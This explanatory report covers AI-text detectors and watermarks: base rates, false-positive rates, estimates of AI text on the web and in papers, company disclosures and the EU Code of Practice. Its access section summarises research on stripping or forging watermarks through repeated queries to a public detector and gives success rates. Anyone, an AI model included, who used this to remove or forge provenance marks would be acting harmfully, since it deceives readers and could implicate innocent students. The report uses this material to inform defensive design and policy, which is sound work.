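*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirmed low false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT, but couldn't measure how much AI text the tools missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. Without that detection rate, data like these can't show how many applicants used AI, but they can still put an upper limit on the share of flags that are wrong, provided human applicants still write much as they did before ChatGPT.

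When marks are common, the detection rate becomes the main source of error in the estimated base rate. If the decoder flags 30% of a collection, raising the false-positive rate f from 0.7% to 1.4% only lowers the estimate from 36.9% to 36.4%. Halving the detection rate to 40% raises the estimate to 74%.

### Estimates for web pages and papers

Researchers have applied such corrections to style-based detectors to estimate how much AI text real collections contain. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a public web archive. They ran Open Pangram, a downloadable detector from Pangram's makers, on every page. For English, they set its threshold to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark.

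On pages from before 2022, Open Pangram flagged far more than 1%: 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The flags clustered by website, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. Some flagged pages could in principle have been early machine text, so the researchers ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of these old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

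Their correction follows the same logic as Rogan and Gladen's. Their statistical model has separate false-positive rates for different languages, page lengths and kinds of website, and they take detection rates from collections of known AI text. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

Using the nominal false-positive rate of 1% instead would have greatly overstated the AI share of bilingual pages, which they estimate at 20%. Suppose Open Pangram catches 72% of the AI pages in this group, about its rate on fully AI-written English benchmarks, and still flags 28.5% of the human ones. It then flags about 37% of all bilingual pages, and the formula with f at 1% gives an AI share of 51%.

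The published interval is probably too narrow. The detection rate for languages other than English comes from a single benchmark of 2023-era AI text, on which Open Pangram caught 36%. If Open Pangram catches half of the AI pages in those languages, their estimated share of AI pages falls from 17% to about 12%, and the overall estimate drops by more than the width of the interval. The result also depends mostly on this one detector, because Binoculars, the other one used on English pages, flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones in the fitted model. That is close to the case where Rogan and Gladen's formula fails.

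In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same detector on English-language pages from the same archive and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of English-only pages at 33% a month later. Pew didn't correct its figure for detector errors, but doing so wouldn't close most of the gap. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 72%, the formula turns 10% into 13%. For the two studies to agree, Pew's setup would have to catch only about 28% of AI pages.

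The teams chose different thresholds and prepared the pages differently. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages where that text was under 500 characters, while Pew used the archive's own copy of the body text. These choices could account for much of the difference, though nobody seems to have tested them side by side.

Pew's data also contain a real example of how heavily the estimated AI share depends on f when AI text is rare. In early 2026 the detector flagged 1.03% of pages on .edu domains, which mostly belong to American universities. Pew Research Center reports that the detector flagged around 1% of all pages from before ChatGPT. If f is 1% and the detection rate is 72%, the estimated AI share of the .edu pages is about 0.04%. But the detector flagged only about 0.5% of .edu pages from before ChatGPT, and using that rate as f gives an estimate of 0.7%,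 more than 15 times as much.

Other methods estimate the share without flagging any text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* describes one that measures how often words occur in human and AI-generated peer reviews, then finds the mixture of the two that best fits a new collection. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports estimates that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024.

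Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used the same approach on the abstracts of computer-science papers on arXiv, a preprint server. For papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share should have been close to zero, the method gave 13.1% for review articles and 1.9% for other papers. They treated these figures as false-positive rates and applied Rogan and Gladen's formula, assuming the method missed nothing. The corrected shares for 2023 to 2025 were 21.4% for review articles and 14.0% for other papers. Without the correction they would have been about 32% and 16%, so the method's bias accounted for more than half of the apparent gap between the two.

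Pangram flagged similar shares of the same kinds of paper, 20.0% and 11.4%, and had no false positives on the early ones. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker when each year is considered separately. For review articles from 2025, Pangram flagged 43%, while the corrected word-frequency method estimated 28%.

Estimates can also differ because researchers define "AI-generated" differently. In reviews of about 600 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2026, the detector EditLens classified 24% as AI-generated, whereas *Sem-Detect* (2026) classified 5%. But EditLens classified another 32% as human-written and refined by AI, and Sem-Detect classified another 61% that way. The totals for any AI involvement, 56% and 66%, are much closer.

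### From a collection to a single text

An estimate for a collection can be good even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong, because false positives and missed texts partly cancel out. Pew ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3. The two models flagged reasonably similar shares of pages and agreed on 96% of pages, but most of that agreement was on pages that neither flagged. The published agreement statistics imply that when one model flagged a page, the other also flagged it only about 63% of the time.

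A text also belongs to many collections. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 33% of English-only pages but on 6% of .edu pages. Suppose a detector flags an English page on a .edu site, and its flags have a likelihood ratio of 80. The probability that the flag is right is 97.5% if we use the 33% base rate and 84% if we use the 6% one. A narrower group, such as English .edu pages by the same department, would probably give a better starting point, but there would be fewer texts for estimating its base rate.

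In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues cite the case as a warning against treating detector scores as verdicts on authorship. Knowing the exact share of AI text among published short stories would only give the judges starting odds. They would still need evidence about this story, such as drafts.

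### Marked text is only part of AI text

Visokay and colleagues' last snapshot dates from mid-August 2026. Anthropic then still described its watermark as a feature of future models, and OpenAI had not announced textGrain. So although nearly a quarter of web pages contained AI text, practically none of that text could carry Claude's or ChatGPT's mark.

A decoder's user can roughly estimate the base rate by multiplying a few fractions. Suppose AI wrote 30% of the articles in a magazine's files, and two-fifths of those came from one company. Suppose also that the company marks three-quarters of its output, because it does not yet cover some models and regions, and that two-thirds of the articles date from after marking began. The base rate for the company's decoder is then 6%. Age alone can make a large difference. Pew's figure of 10% for all pages rises to 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's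 release.

Editing is harder to handle, because the decoder may no longer find the mark in an edited text. 樊 reports that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. If the decoder flags 10% of a collection at a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a base rate of 9.9% if the texts are unedited and 56% if writers typically replaced a quarter of the words. The share of flags that are correct rises only from 91% to 96%. An estimate that uses the detection rate for unedited text therefore roughly measures how many texts still carry a usable mark, rather than how many were originally marked.

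The base rate also rises as companies extend their watermarks to more models. The next table uses invented shares for one school, whose decoder has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% throughout.

| Month in 2026 | Essays marked | Essays flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| August | 0.1% | 1.1% | 7% |
| October | 1% | 1.8% | 45% |
| December | 5% | 5.0% | 81% |

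A teacher who learned in August that most flags were wrong would be mistaken to assume that this still held in December. The relevant base rate is the one at the time the student wrote the essay, not at the time the teacher checked it.

The base rate can depend on location as much as on time. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rollout in ChatGPT begins in the EU, while customers who build on its models can opt in anywhere. Suppose students in both Paris and Boston use ChatGPT for 20% of their essays. If nearly all of those essays carry the mark in Paris, but only 0.1% of all essays carry it in Boston, about 95% of flags are correct in Paris and 7% in Boston.

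The rollout does give schools a good way to measure f. An essay from the spring of 2026 can't carry Claude's watermark, so any flag from Claude's decoder is a false positive. A school with access to the decoder could run it on its own old essays, much as Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022. That would measure the false-positive rate for the school's own mix of texts under the key Anthropic uses.

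### Random sweeps and suspected texts

So far the base rate has described a whole collection, which assumes that someone checks every text or a random sample. But many checks happen because a reader already suspects something. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 essays are marked, and teachers suspect 30% of the marked essays and 3% of the unmarked ones. The decoder again flags 80% of marked essays and 1% of unmarked ones.

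| | Sweep of all essays | Suspected essays only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Essays checked | 100,000 | 3,270 |
| Base rate among them | 1% | 9.2% |
| Correct flags | 800 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 990 | 30 |
| Flags that are right | 45% | 89% |

Suspicion is weak evidence, since more than nine in ten suspected essays are unmarked, but testing only suspected essays makes a flag twice as likely to be right. It also means the school finds 240 marked essays instead of 800. If the school then tested every essay because its flags had been so reliable, the flags would lose that reliability.

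This benefit depends on the teacher and the detector making different mistakes. That is a fair assumption for most watermark checks, because a teacher's sense that an essay sounds artificial is unrelated to the watermark key. The assumption is much weaker for a style-based detector, because plain, predictable prose may both worry the teacher and trigger the detector. In that case, the detector might flag 10% of the human-written essays the teacher suspects, instead of 1%. The wrong flags would rise from 30 to 297, and only 45% of all flags would be right, no better than in the sweep.

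Nobody can infer the base rate for a whole collection from a set of suspected texts either. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full texts of 430 computer-science papers whose abstracts it had already flagged, and it flagged 249 of them (58%). That rate applies only to papers with flagged abstracts, and the 249 make up about 7% of the 3,600 papers in the original sample. The true share of full texts that Pangram would flag across the sample could be higher, because the researchers didn't run it on the full texts of papers with unflagged abstracts.

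## What developers and regulators disclose, and what a full report contains

A school needs the detector's error rates as well as a good estimate of its own base rate to work out how many of its flags are correct. As of early December 2026, the companies that mark their text publish only some of these error rates, and the EU's rules leave them a lot of freedom over what they measure and whom they tell.

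### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI gives the most figures. According to Rijo, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's textGrain detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. For mathematics, which leaves less choice of words, OpenAI called the detection rates "substantially lower" but gave no percentages in the text of its announcement. Editing also lowers the detection rate, to as little as 17% in the synonym test that 樊 describes.

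The table shows what these rates would mean for someone with a flagged text, assuming that the 1% target is met exactly and that all the marked texts are of the kind in that row.

| Marked texts | Detection rate | Flags that are right, 10% base rate | Flags that are right, 1% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | 80% | 90% | 45% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | 95% | 91% | 49% |
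| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced | 66% | 88% | 40% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 17% | 65% | 15% |

Doubling the length cuts the share of missed passages from 20% to 5% but barely improves the predictive value, because the detector still flags 1% of unmarked texts. A stricter threshold would help much more. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a detector that catches 95% of marked passages at a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 60% at a rate of 1 in 10,000. With a base rate of 1%, the share of flags that are right would rise from 49% to 98%. But OpenAI's detector outputs only whether it found a watermark, so users can't apply a stricter threshold.

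The 1% is also a target, not an error rate measured on a described set of texts. If the actual false-positive rate on a school's essays were 2%, the 49% in the table would fall to 32%.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". 樊 reports that the company also warns that a watermark can't show how much of a text a person wrote, who is legally responsible for it, which account produced it or whether its facts are correct. In October OpenAI said it would add details to its technical report in the coming weeks and release the technology as open source. Outsiders could then count false positives themselves, though not with OpenAI's key.

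Anthropic's help page on marking gives no false-positive rate, detection rate or minimum length, and doesn't describe any test texts. Anthropic warns there that a "very short" passage may not give a reliable signal. It also warns that a detected mark isn't conclusive because, for example, someone else may have written the original or the text may have changed since Claude processed it. In both examples, the mark really is there. A teacher who read the page would learn several ways the detector can miss Claude's text, but not that it could flag an essay Claude never touched. Anthropic says it will publish more detailed technical guidance.

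Google DeepMind's public SynthID-Text code lets researchers run a decoder with their own key, as Nemecek and colleagues did. Researchers can learn a lot about the method from such tests, but the tests can't establish a false-positive rate for Gemini's detector, which has a different key, different training and possibly different thresholds. They can't establish one for Claude's detector either.

### The EU Code of Practice

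The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how AI companies can comply with the EU's marking rule. Companies choose whether to sign, and those that do must follow the measures worded with "will", while measures worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional. Ball (2026) notes in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that systems on the EU market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply with the rule.

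The Code exempts "very short text", currently text under 200 tokens, from watermarking. According to its glossary, current techniques work at that length with "at least a basic level of reliability", and the limit should fall as methods improve. In the earlier bell-curve illustration, a one-in-a-million threshold caught only 6% of marked passages of that length. Companies must therefore mark many texts that are too short for a strict test to detect reliably.

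Measures 3.2 and 4.2 require much of what a good test needs. Signatories must measure error rates on their own marked content and on other content, possibly including the output of other AI systems. As far as possible, they must not test on data they used to train or develop the system. They must report how accuracy varies with the length, diversity and meaning of the content. They must test before release and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real use. A company that did all this thoroughly would probably discover problems like the high false-positive rate that Wang and Li found on Chinese web pages.

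However, the Code requires companies to demonstrate "low error rates" without defining "low" or setting a numerical limit. It doesn't name a test corpus either, and until recognized benchmarks exist, companies can use their own. It doesn't mention base rates or predictive values.

Its definition of an error rate is also loose. The glossary relates the term to the probability that a detector misclassifies some content as "AI-generated or manipulated" and mentions the false-positive rate as one way to break it down, but it doesn't specify the denominator. Suppose a detector flags 1% of unmarked texts and the company tests it on a collection that is 90% marked. False positives are then 0.1% of all the texts, and the company could arguably report that as its error rate. The definition also fits watermark decoders badly. If Claude's decoder flags an essay by Gemini by chance, it has labeled AI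 text as AI text, which isn't an error under this definition.

Under Measure 2.3, the results shown to users must be easy to understand and must state whether they come from a watermark, metadata or some other technique. Companies may also state how much of the content their system generated, or which parts. The Code does not require a confidence score, a p-value or an error rate. Users must be able to download a signed result with a timestamp and a hash (a short code computed from the submitted text). This could help a student prove which version of an essay a school tested, but the result needn't include the threshold used.

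The Code also does not clearly require companies to publish their test results. Measure 4.2 requires them to "test and report" but does not say to whom, and supervising authorities can ask for compliance documents. A company could therefore comply fully without disclosing a false-positive rate to a teacher who relies on its detector.

The lack of a limit on false-positive rates is easier to defend than the lack of a duty to publish them. A limit of 1% would be far too loose for someone who checks a million texts, while a limit of one in a million would make most detectors nearly useless on 200-token texts. Companies could also meet any limit by raising the detection threshold and missing more marked text. These problems don't justify withholding measured rates from people who have to interpret a flag.

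The Code's rules on interoperability could also affect false positives. Someone who doesn't know which AI system might have written a text may have to try every company's detector, and each one adds to the chance of a false flag. By February 2, 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of several solutions. One is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which company's detector to use. This would reduce the number of tests to one, if ordinary text rarely seems to contain a signpost by chance. Another is a detector shared by many companies, which would still need a correction for the number of tests it runs.

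### Who should be able to use a detector?

The Code generally requires companies to offer detection to the public if the public may see the content. It makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text (plain text that isn't in a file) because their detectors may give "misleading or low-confidence results". Companies can restrict these detectors to verified experts until more reliable ones become standard. OpenAI divides access in the same way. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a verification tool for images and audio that anyone can use, but researchers and expert organizations must apply to use its text detector.

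One reason for the restriction is that many people would misread the results. A detector open to everyone would check so many texts that it would produce many false flags, and many of the people who saw them would never have heard of a base rate. Another reason is that a detector can help people remove the watermark. Li Xiang, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that attackers could keep rewriting and resubmitting a text until the detector no longer found the mark. Li thinks that if access is widened, there should still be limits on who can use the detector and how often, and rules for interpreting the results.

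Critics object that a mark most people can't check does little for transparency. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", meaning that software can read a disclosure but the person looking at the content can't. Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, told Byrne that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2026).

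Restricted access also puts accused students at a disadvantage. Educational organizations can apply to use Anthropic's detector, but nothing on its help page suggests that individual students can. A student whose school flags an essay may be unable to repeat the check or see whether the detector also flags essays they wrote before Claude existed.

Outside researchers need access to a detector to measure its false-positive rate. The Code requires signatories to offer independent researchers free use of their detectors "without any restriction on the volume of requests", so a researcher could in principle submit the three million unmarked texts needed to support a rate of one in a million. But the Code also allows access controls for text detectors and encourages rate limits as a defense against attacks. It isn't clear how a company should reconcile these provisions.

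In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested how much a public detector would help an attacker, using several watermarks with the false-positive rate set at 0.1%. For a Gumbel-max watermark with a single key, paraphrasing removed the mark from 70% of texts even without access to a detector. Access to a detector that answered only yes or no raised this to 81%. Such a detector barely helped with forgery, in which someone adds a company's mark to text its model didn't write, and forgery succeeded at most about 1% of the time for any of the watermarks. When the detector revealed a score for every token, however, removal almost always worked on the Gumbel-max watermark and forgery succeeded on up to 56% of texts.

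According to Milis and colleagues, a detector that returns a p-value helps an attacker almost as much as one that reveals the token scores. Reporting a p-value gives a teacher much more information than a yes or no, but it could also help someone plant Claude's mark in another student's essay. False-positive rates don't cover that risk, because a forged mark isn't a chance match.

One proposal is to split the watermark between two keys. The company releases a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. An attacker who uses the public detector changes only the public half of the signal, and the company can test for the resulting imbalance. The strongest forgery method tried succeeded on almost every text, but the imbalance test caught most of the forgeries.

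The public detector would be weaker because half of the tokens carry no signal for it, as with the dual watermark described earlier. The second test also adds errors. If each test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company would wrongly classify about 0.2% of unmarked texts as either watermarked or stripped of a watermark.

A reasonable compromise is to give everyone a yes-or-no answer at a strict threshold and give p-values only to vetted users. The Code already encourages companies to consider tiered access to detailed results. Experiments by Milis and colleagues suggest that this compromise would add only modestly to the existing risk of removal, though the experiments mostly used one small model's answers to general questions. The compromise wouldn't fully solve the accused student's problem, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A school that acts on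 a flag could be required to give the student the p-value it received.

### What a full report contains

Researchers have already proposed or used most parts of a good test report. For example, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three levels of entropy in *EntroBench*. They found that the methods performed inconsistently across the levels, which is a good reason to report results by kind of text. The table combines such ideas into one list, which is a suggestion, not an established standard.

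| Item | What to report | Who has proposed or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score or p-value that triggers a flag, fixed before the test | Cui and colleagues; Milis and colleagues |
| Unmarked texts | Their sources and number, including text from other AI systems | *Three Bricks*; Keleş and colleagues; Code of Practice |
| False flags | The count, with a 95% interval or upper limit | *TANGO* |
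| Groups and lengths | Separate results for each kind of text, language and length | Wang and Li; Qin and colleagues; Code of Practice |
| Number of tests | How many passages, keys or decoders the tester tried on each text, and any correction | Sander and colleagues; Fu and Russell |
| Detection rate | The share of marked texts caught at the same threshold | Dugan and colleagues; Jabarian and Imas |
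| Predictive value | The share of flags that would be right at several base rates | Axelsson; Schnell |

All the figures should describe the same version of the detector at the same threshold. Otherwise, a company could quote a 95% detection rate measured at a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, alongside a one-in-a-million false-positive rate measured at a much stricter threshold. Both figures would be true, but no user could get both at once. The report should also include the date of the test, whether the test used the deployed key, and how the tester counted "uncertain" results and human texts that an AI had edited.

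OpenAI's published figures cover part of this list. They include a target false-positive rate and detection rates for two text lengths, some subjects and different amounts of editing. Anthropic's help page covers none of the seven items.

### An invented report

Suppose a company tests its decoder on 400-token passages and publishes these results. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
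| Threshold | A p-value of one in a million or lower, fixed before the test |
| Unmarked texts | 3,000,000 different texts, none of them used in development |
| False flags | 12, or 4 in a million (95% interval about 2 to 7 in a million) |
| Number of tests | One per text, under the deployed key |
| Detection rate | 600 of 1,000 marked texts, or 60% (95% interval 57% to 63%) |
| Predictive value at a 10% base rate | Above 99.9% |
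| Predictive value at a 0.1% base rate | About 99.3% |
| Predictive value at a 0.001% base rate | 60% |

The interval for the false flags allows for chance, since the company wouldn't get exactly 12 flags each time if it repeated the test on new texts of the same kinds. A count of 12 is compatible with a long-run average of about 6 to 21 flags per three million texts, or 2 to 7 per million. This assumes that the texts are independent. If several of the flagged texts were versions of the same lease, the range would need to be wider.

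At a base rate of 0.001%, a million texts contain ten marked ones. The decoder catches six of them and wrongly flags about four unmarked ones, so 60% of its flags are right. Because the false-positive rate is uncertain, this share, the predictive value, could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. At a base rate of 10%, it stays above 99.9% across the same range of false-positive rates.

The measured rate is also four times the nominal one. At one in a million, the company should have seen about three false flags, and its interval excludes that rate. The company should therefore calculate predictive values from the measured rate, as it does here. A breakdown by kind of text shows where most of the extra flags come from:

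| Unmarked texts | Number | False flags | Rate per million (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Essays, news and fiction | 1,500,000 | 1 | 0.7 (0.02 to 3.7) |
| Contracts and forms | 300,000 | 7 | 23 (9 to 48) |
| Source code | 200,000 | 2 | 10 (1 to 36) |
| Output of other AI systems | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2 (0.2 to 7) |

The false-positive rate for essays, news and fiction is consistent with the nominal rate. Contracts and forms had seven false flags, compared with 0.3 expected at the nominal rate. A law firm that checks mostly contracts should use the rate of 23 in a million. About 96% of its flags would be right at a base rate of 0.1%, but only about 20% at a base rate of 0.001%. The real share of correct flags would probably be lower in both cases, because contracts leave little choice of words and the decoder may catch fewer than 60% of marked ones.

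A report should also give separate results for different text lengths. Suppose the company cuts the same texts to 200 tokens and tests them again at the same threshold. It gets nine false flags instead of 12, but the decoder catches only 110 of the 1,000 marked texts. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 97% of the flags would still be right, so a teacher could rely on a flag almost as much as before. But the decoder would miss 89% of the marked texts, so the teacher could conclude very little from the absence of a flag.
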